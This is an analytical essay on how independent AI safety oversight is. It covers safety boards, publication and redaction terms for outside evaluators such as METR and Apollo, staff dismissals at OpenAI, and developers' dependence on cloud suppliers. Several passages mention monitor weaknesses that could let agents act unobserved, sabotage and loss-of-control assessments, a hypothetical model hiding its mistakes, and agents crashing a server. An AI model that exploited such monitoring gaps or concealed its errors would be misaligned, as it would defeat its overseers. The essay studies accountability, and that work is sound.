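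Case histories make safety boards look worse than they are, because their successes often go unnoticed. If an awkward question from Kolter's committee leads OpenAI to spend another month on repairs, the public sees only a later launch date. A board may also have its greatest effect before it meets, when engineers drop a plan they expect it to reject. Failures become public more often, through former employees, lawsuits and angry directors, though some no doubt stay hidden too. Case histories also cannot show what a company would have done without its board. OpenAI, for example, might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra even without a committee.

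| Board | Defined trigger | Own information | Power to stop | Secure members | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board (Microsoft and OpenAI) | Capability thresholds; levels not public | Documents from the two companies' staff; anything more not public | Review required before release; Microsoft ran a test without it | Not public | Not public |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | "Safety and security" matters; scope not public | Company briefings, and the chair may observe the corporation's board; no known staff | Yes, for releases; for training and testing, not public | Terms of removal not public; most directors also serve the corporation | Decisions not public, except for testimony about delays |
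| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | None known for individual models | Notice of some corporate actions; the rest not public | Only indirectly, by electing and replacing directors | Yes against management; a supermajority of shareholders can change the trust | Appointments of directors; deliberations not public |
| Ethics board (DeepMind) | Reportedly the creation of artificial general intelligence | Not public | Reportedly control of that technology | Not public | Not public |
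| Independent review panel (DeepMind Health) | Yearly review, not tied to a product launch | Yes, with a budget for outside reviews | No | No; it ended when the business moved into Google | Two published annual reports |

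## Publication terms and what was published

Outsiders know little about what safety boards decide because most companies never promised to publish it. When a company uses outside evaluators, a contract usually settles who may publish what. No contract between two competing developers is public. The terms of the 2025 joint tests are unknown, although both reports from those tests named serious faults. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced agreements with outside evaluators, and these are the best evidence of what a developer will accept from people who examine its models.

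A Reuters investigation, which The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, found that both companies feared evaluators' staff might take secrets to rivals, so a rival would probably get less access than these evaluators did. Companies generally want more say in what a tester publishes when the tester has seen more. A rival that tests only released models learns few secrets, so its partner has less reason to control the report.

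### From full freedom to veto

| Term | What the company can do before publication | What readers learn about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | Nothing | The company has removed nothing |
| Advance sight | Read the draft and comment | Only what the evaluator chooses to tell them |
| Redaction within listed categories | Remove stated kinds of information, such as customer data | That something is missing, and usually what kind of thing |
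| Redaction that the evaluator may not disclose | Remove sensitive information | Nothing |
| Veto | Block the report or any part of it | Nothing, and perhaps not even that a test took place |

Full freedom is easiest to get for models already on sale, as with Gray Swan's self-funded risk tracker.

A company that sees a report before publication can change it through comments, even if it cannot delete anything. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI, which redacted non-public information from their report and also gave feedback. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried about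 deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their choices in drafting, editing and redacting. A publication clause can't remove that pressure, because evaluators need developers to invite them again.

The effect of a redaction clause depends largely on how the contract defines what the company can remove. Suppose an imaginary developer, Birch, tests an unreleased model for its competitor, Alder, and finds that the model hides its mistakes. If Alder may remove only customer data, the finding stays in. But if it may remove "confidential information", it can argue that every unpublished test result is confidential, which makes the clause much like a veto. Reuters saw a roughly similar contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

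A veto over publication is less harmful when readers know about it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it stated at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything, but they knew to allow for that possibility.

### How the terms changed

METR has reviewed developers' work under several kinds of publication terms, so its publications are a useful record of how those terms have changed. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) saw an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review and used a checklist to ask the company to confirm the assumptions the argument seemed to depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so readers knew that an outsider had checked the assumptions but couldn't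 check them themselves.

The next step was an industry-wide report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to METR's posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement, but warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The companies may have found this freedom easier to grant because a finding about four developers does not embarrass any one of them in particular. METR still needed approval for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which concerned only OpenAI.

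In September, Amodei wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. One of them said that Anthropic's position had softened by October 8.

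The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A review published later that month followed a stricter rule, so either that review was an exception or OpenAI adopted its standard practice afterwards.

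Developers have reason to worry about secrets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the same person from comparing two companies' practices, and few people are qualified to do this work.

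More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators tell readers about redactions and limits on access.

### Three agreements compared

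Three agreements show how far the terms vary. Of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November, the table includes only Apollo Research, because its published terms are the most detailed.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Announced October 15, 2026 | Announced November 16, 2026 |
| Size | Two researchers for three weeks | Six people; length not public | Six people for four months |
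| Access | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and under escort | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, training data, training records and model versions, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Approval of staff | Some technical staff available; who chose them is not public | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo may suggest candidates |
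| Payment | Not public | Anthropic expects evaluators to take no funding from the developer | Not public for this agreement |
| Redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow, listed categories | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and it may dispute them | Yes, and it may explain their effect on its conclusions |

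METR and Redwood tested the software that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unobserved. According to a Reuters story published by CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary that did not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

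The public summary is good evidence that OpenAI will allow an embarrassing finding to be published, but it tells readers little about how much OpenAI withheld, because the agreement to publish only a summary probably kept out far more than redaction did. The summary came out on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended, and described a system that OpenAI had been expanding even during the review. Such a delay gives the company time to fix faults before attackers read about them, but in the meantime customers rely on safeguards that the company knows are weak.

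Anthropic's October agreement gives METR much more freedom. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to a Reuters story in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The same terms do not apply to everyone. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator:

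- The lowest tier carries out narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
- The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
- The top tier, which so far contains only METR, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

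The tiers are a reasonable way to build trust, but they also give evaluators a reason to please the company. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore needs Anthropic's approval for its report while Anthropic decides whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier. An auditor would call this a self-interest threat. The threat would be smaller if Anthropic published its criteria for moving evaluators up.

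Even at the top tier, METR's access has limits, and accounts of them differ slightly. That Reuters story in CNA reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design) were off limits, while an earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed "certain model architecture details" among the permitted redactions. Architecture is a valuable secret, but it also matters for safety because some designs make a model's reasoning much harder for people to read. METR could still test how readable the reasoning is, but it might not be able to tell the public why a new model's reasoning was harder to read.

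Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, and a bank can't make them leave. Nothing in the announcement suggests that METR could stay if Anthropic wanted it to leave.

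Since Anthropic announced the agreement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. The first came out five days after the announcement, so METR had probably done much of the work earlier.

The terms for OpenAI's other three assessors differ from Apollo's. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have not agreed on the scope of a second assessment. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot tell the public about results for internal-only models, according to thezvi. Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, plans to publish some of what it learns. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would examine how test results affect OpenAI's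 decisions to release models, so it could be the most useful of these assessments for questions about independence.

Payment is the least documented part of all three agreements. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and take no funding from it. That rule could be awkward to apply to Faculty, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, because its owner, the consulting firm Accenture, has a business partnership with Anthropic. OpenAI described its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI does not tie assessors' pay to their results.

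Fees are only one way for money to affect judgement. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to reporting by The Information that thezvi relays, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a later offer is still possible. METR is less exposed because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it cannot buy access with that money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

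### Apollo's rule on statements by employees

Interviews can reveal things that documents leave out, such as which warnings managers ignored. But under Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

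Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo can check the system's logs for a gap and, if it finds one, publish that finding without OpenAI's confirmation. If the logs are missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo must ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement. If OpenAI does, readers have the company's formal confirmation as well as the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement relevant to Apollo's conclusions.

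The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember events, repeat rumours and sometimes have grudges, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark as if it were an official statement. A formal attestation is also harder to disown later. Financial auditors similarly ask a company's managers to confirm key facts in writing. Under international auditing standards, an auditor who cannot get the most basic of these confirmations must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Apollo has no such duty, but it could reasonably refuse to endorse a claim after OpenAI declined an important attestation.

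The rule can expose the source. To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, so it may be able to guess who said it. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). An employee who knows this may prefer to say nothing. Private interviews like those METR proposed would help only if Apollo could check a statement without revealing where it came from.

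How much Apollo may say about a refusal also matters. If it can write "OpenAI declined to confirm whether monitoring ran throughout training", readers learn nearly as much as they would from the original statement. They learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation", because a company has reason to refuse a false statement as well as an embarrassing true one. Apollo's right to explain how a refusal affects its conclusions suggests that it can give the fuller version, but this won't be clear until its first report.

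### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees had a particular reason to be cautious by the time Apollo announced these terms. On October 1, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were safety researchers accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all recently posted about AI safety on social media, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*), and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he was allowed to say so.

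OpenAI gave its fullest account on October 9, in a note from its research leaders that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations.

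The researchers disputed this account in an open letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They did not believe they had exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders. They said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They also denied being the source of an article by The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that they believe OpenAI dismissed them for safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext.

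Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whose account is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, so the researchers' letter may leave out something important, or the company may be overstating a minor lapse. The three had been closely involved in the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This fits both accounts, because the work would have given them reasons to share information with outsiders and might also have made them unpopular with managers.

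The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. OpenAI needs to be able to punish leaks, and would be unlikely to let evaluators in if it couldn't. But because it has not explained the breach, its remaining staff can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them fired. Some will probably say less than the rules allow. The evaluator's report then omits information that no redaction clause covers, and neither the evaluator nor the report's readers know what is missing.

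The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning its partnerships with evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four of the evaluators the following month, but the three researchers saw those agreements as a retreat from what the company had promised.

### The promise of "employee-like access"

On September 12, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. In the week he left the company, Balesni watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

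The critics base their case mostly on the terms themselves. An OpenAI employee who studies safety can search internal messages, follow a lead into another team's work and ask anyone about it. The new assessors work within an agreed scope and can't use Slack, the company's internal messaging system. As Mother Jones noted, METR argued in October that outside experimenters should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

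thezvi raises a further objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors will mostly study models and tests. In the Hugging Face case, though, people also made mistakes, such as resuming cyber evaluations after agents had crashed a server. An evaluator who looks only at models could miss that kind of failure completely.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, it described the access as "deep" and said assessors would use some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. It called the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It said it was balancing access against security and confidentiality, and that the field had not yet agreed on standards for this kind of work.

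That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and Apollo itself called its agreement an ambitious first step toward broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It does not show that OpenAI has met its pledge, though OpenAI did not quite claim that it had. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessment but does not specify how assessors should work. The critics are right that, on current terms, the access falls short of an employee's. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer, so it is harder for OpenAI to argue that security rules out better access.

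An evaluator can publish everything it found and still give an incomplete picture, because lack of time can limit an assessment as much as lack of access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and a more complete set arrived only on their last visit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong.

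### What a clean report is worth

A report that mentions no serious fault should make readers more confident in a model. How much more depends on whether the report would have mentioned a serious fault if evaluators had found one.

Suppose that 30 percent of new models have a serious fault. Birch's tests flag 80 percent of the faulty models and wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 models, 600 are faulty and 1,400 are sound. The tests flag 480 of the faulty models and miss 120. They also flag 70 of the sound models and pass the other 1,330.

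If Birch publishes everything, 1,450 models get a clean report, and 120 of those are faulty. The chance that a model with a clean report has a serious fault is therefore 120 / 1,450, or about 8 percent. The same calculation in probabilities, using Bayes' rule, is:

0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.725 ≈ 0.083

Now suppose that the developers silently withhold half of all bad findings, so that the published reports look clean. This adds 240 faulty models and 35 sound ones to the group with clean reports. The group now has 1,725 models, of which 360 are faulty, and the chance of a fault rises to about 21 percent:

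0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.975) = 0.18 / 0.8625 ≈ 0.209

| What happens to bad findings | Faulty models with a clean report | All models with a clean report | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch publishes all of them | 120 | 1,450 | 8% |
| The developers silently withhold half | 360 | 1,725 | 21% |
| The developers silently withhold all | 600 | 2,000 | 30% |

If the developers withhold every bad finding, readers learn nothing new from a clean report. Medical research has a similar problem, called publication bias, in which disappointing trials stay unpublished.

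Better tests do little to fix this. If Birch's tests caught 95 percent of faults instead of 80, a clean report would lower the chance of a fault to about 2 percent with full publication, but only to about 19 percent if half of the bad findings were withheld. The publication terms therefore matter more to a report's reliability than the quality of the tests, at least when the tests are already fairly good.

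Marking redactions lets readers distinguish reports with gaps from those without. Suppose the developers still remove half of all bad findings but mark each removal. A clean report without marks then implies an 8 percent chance of a fault, the same as under full publication. If the developers redact only bad findings, a marked report is as alarming as an openly bad one, since 240 of the 275 models with marked reports, or 87 percent, are faulty.

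Real reports also contain innocent redactions. If a fifth of the genuinely clean reports carry marks that protect trade secrets, 264 of the 565 marked reports concern faulty models. That is about 47 percent, which is still a strong warning. But if every report carries at least one mark, the marks no longer help readers identify faulty models, and the chance of a fault when a report shows none returns to 21 percent. A developer could therefore get the benefits of silence by redacting something harmless in every report.

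A redaction mark alone is therefore a weak safeguard. Readers also need to know what kind of information is missing and whether its removal affects the conclusions. METR can comment on this at Anthropic, and Apollo can at OpenAI, but METR and Redwood could not do so independently under the terms of the summer review at OpenAI.

Restricting access can do as much damage as withholding findings. If a narrow scope meant that Birch's tests caught only 40 percent of faults instead of 80, the chance of a serious fault after a clean report would again be 21 percent, even if Birch published every word. Redaction marks would not alert readers to the undetected faults, because Birch would have no findings about them to redact. Readers would need a list of what Birch could not examine, and Apollo has promised to include one in each of its two reports.

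## Shared computing and what regulators found

A tester who is free to publish her findings can still go easy on a competitor that supplies her company's chips. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and developers rent many of them from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also build their own models. These suppliers can raise prices, delay new capacity or end the service without breaking any agreement about safety testing. They may also own shares in their customers, and they can often see how much computing a customer uses and when.

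Competition regulators in Britain and the United States have read unpublished contracts and internal messages. Their reports are the best evidence of how much power these suppliers hold, although both removed many of the most informative details before publication.

### Chips, models and testing software

Two developers can share infrastructure at three layers, and each creates a different kind of dependence.

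| Layer | What the supplier can do | What the supplier may see | What makes the customer less dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Raise prices, delay new chips, serve its own models first, end the contract | The size and timing of the customer's work, and its plans for growth | Other suppliers; a long notice period |
| Access to the supplier's models | Withdraw access or restrict what the customer may do with it | The questions that testers ask | Guaranteed access for a fixed period |
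| Common testing software | Change the software or stop maintaining it | Test results, if the tests run on the supplier's servers | A copy that each company can run and alter for itself |

Losing computing capacity does the most damage, because a developer without enough chips cannot train its next model or serve its customers. Losing access to a competitor's models hurts the testing team more than the company. When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in 2025, OpenAI could still run its business.

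Shared testing software creates little pressure, but it can lead both companies to miss the same faults. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, each have a tool that misses 20 percent of serious faults. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, a fault has a 4 percent chance of escaping both (0.20 × 0.20). If both companies use Alder's tool, the chance is 20 percent, and their matching results look like independent confirmation. Real tools tend to miss some of the same faults, so a second one helps less than this calculation suggests. The companies could keep most of the benefit by sharing the program that runs the tests while writing their own scenarios and grading the answers separately.

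### Three levels of control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a partnership if it gives one company enough control over another to count as a merger. UK law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
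- A controlling interest is outright legal control, usually through a majority of the votes.

"Policy" here means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The CMA looks at votes and board seats, but also at supply contracts and loans. Material influence varies in degree, and no clear line separates it from de facto control.

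The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explained that a computing contract could give a supplier material influence if it made the developer so dependent that the supplier could influence its commercial policy. Two warning signs are a requirement to buy only from that supplier and terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology. The CMA found neither in the case of Mistral, a French developer, and concluded that Microsoft had no material influence over it. Microsoft provided a fairly modest share of Mistral's contracted computing, and Mistral did not need Microsoft's consent for its decisions. Microsoft had also invested only €15 million, which would have become less than 1 percent of Mistral's shares.

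The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* noted that a supplier can meet this test without owning any shares, because economic dependence can be enough. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, objected that the test was so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any investment. That objection is fair for companies that have to predict whether regulators will investigate, but the test is still a useful checklist for judging a developer's independence, which doesn't require knowing exactly where the legal line falls.

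### The British decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI

The CMA went on to examine three larger partnerships, each between a developer and a supplier with competing models.

| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | September 2024 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
| Investment | $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares and convertible debt; amounts redacted | More than $13 billion |
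| Computing | Main supplier, but not exclusive | Not exclusive | Exclusive for years; from January 2025, first refusal on most new capacity |
| Result | Material influence left undecided | No material influence | A high degree of material influence, but not control |

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal met neither threshold for this kind of review. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not supply at least 25 percent of any product or service in Britain. The CMA did say that computing contracts, distribution deals and Amazon's right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues could each contribute to material influence. Amazon denied having any. This was the harder of the two Anthropic cases because Amazon was Anthropic's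 main supplier of computing at the time.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no votes, no seat on Anthropic's board and no power to withhold consent under its supply contracts. Google did have a right to be consulted on significant business issues, which the CMA took seriously in principle. But other investors had the same or similar rights and might want Anthropic to do different things, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice. The two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters.

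Anthropic's other suppliers counted heavily in its favour with the CMA, which concluded that the company appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on any one source. It bought computing from Amazon as well as Google, sold its models through several channels, and kept raising money from a range of investors.

This reasoning is convincing for most commercial decisions. Amazon and Google compete for cloud customers, so each has reason to resist a plan that favours the other. It is less convincing for safety, where their interests may coincide. Both own part of Anthropic and would probably lose money if it published an alarming report about Claude, so having several investors doesn't protect such a report.

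### Microsoft's hold over OpenAI

Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The deadline for challenging that influence had passed by the time of the CMA's inquiry, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA began to suspect this after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events around Altman's dismissal. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. It then hired Altman temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to resign. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without this support, though his executives and staff also played an important part. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's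 board, but its ability to offer the staff jobs weakened the directors' position more than a single vote would have.

The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which could reduce OpenAI's incentive to act independently. It based this partly on internal documents and OpenAI's own submissions. According to the published decision, Microsoft's conduct affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but redactions hide exactly what Microsoft did.

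OpenAI's account of the relationship changed during the inquiry. At first it said that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The description is redacted. OpenAI had reasons to play down the relationship while regulators were considering whether to intervene, and to complain about it once it wanted better terms. The internal documents are more reliable than either statement because their writers were not addressing a regulator.

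Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The CMA described a collaboration proposed in 2023 between OpenAI and a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. OpenAI discussed the proposal with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal to put ChatGPT features on Apple's devices did go ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

The CMA decided that Microsoft could strongly influence OpenAI but could not control what it did. OpenAI had found new investors, made its own deals and, in January 2025, loosened its computing contract with Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to the contract change, which let OpenAI build extra capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API business and the right of first refusal on most new capacity.

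TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected the government's push for economic growth had shaped the outcome. The critics offered no direct evidence, and the CMA's reasoning is coherent as far as outsiders can follow it. But "clears" is misleading, because the CMA found that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI and concluded that it had no power to review the partnership. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

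### What the American inquiry found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the same three partnerships more broadly, ordering the five companies in January 2024 to hand over documents. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the contracts without judging whether anyone broke the law. The FTC noted when it released the report that each of the three cloud companies also develops AI models. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, so readers usually cannot tell which developer accepted it.

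At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff cautioned that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees. One person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's nonprofit board and gave up that seat in 2024. OpenAI then planned regular meetings with its main partners, partly to strengthen "collaboration across safety and security". These meetings could help both sides fix faults, but they also give an investor a regular chance to comment on safety work.

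Several partnerships limited what the developer could offer to other cloud companies. In at least one, the models on the partner's cloud had to match those on the developer's own API. According to the FTC, the developer therefore could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. This directly affects decision independence, because a cautious developer might want to start with its own API, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. Under this contract, it would have to launch on the partner's cloud at the same time or wait.

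The contracts also required developers to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The FTC's staff called this "circular spending".

| Partnership | Reported investment by January 2025 | Reported commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest investment |
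| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

A developer that has promised billions to one supplier has less to spend on a second, which makes it harder to leave the first. The partnership's discount also makes leaving harder, because a developer that moved its work elsewhere might have to pay the ordinary price. Some of the discounts in the documents were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised.

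The supplier takes less risk. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. Likewise, a supplier that ended a contract out of anger might soon find another use for the chips. Its shares in the developer give it a better reason for restraint, because ending the contract would damage its own investment.

### What suppliers can see

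The inquiry also found that at least one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for its partner's own API. One partnership's contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One of the five companies called the developers' financial information "very sensitive". A cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting AI developers' computing needs.

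Some of the information was technical. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A promise not to keep data, like the one reportedly planned for the 2026 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, could prevent that use. One document described partnerships as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model could compete.

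Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point in public in November 2023. The FTC quotes him as saying that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing, data and rights to continue the work alone. A developer that threatens to leave has less leverage over a supplier in that position.

This knowledge matters for safety tests as well as for competition. If Birch tests its models on Alder's servers, Alder may be able to tell from the workload, without reading Birch's files, that Birch has started a large evaluation or postponed a launch. A contract can forbid Alder's cloud staff to tell its model developers, but Birch would find a breach hard to detect without technical checks.

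*Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration because the FTC had done the work under President Biden. The change of administration is a reason to doubt that enforcement will follow, but it does not make the report's account of the contract terms in 2024 less reliable.

### New terms and more suppliers

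The companies have changed these arrangements since the regulators examined them. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI became freer to get additional capacity elsewhere, but a purchase of that size still ties the two companies together.

Court filings reported by The New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, had no voting rights and could not own more than 15 percent. That October, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In November, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

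By the end of 2025, three companies with competing models had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing. OpenAI had also begun to buy computing from Google, so both developers were running some of their work in a direct competitor's data centres. Using several suppliers protects a developer if one turns hostile, but it also increases the number of companies that the developer's testers may not want to offend. An Anthropic researcher who evaluated Google's Gemini, for example, would be assessing the product of a shareholder and major supplier.

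### Commercial control and safety decisions

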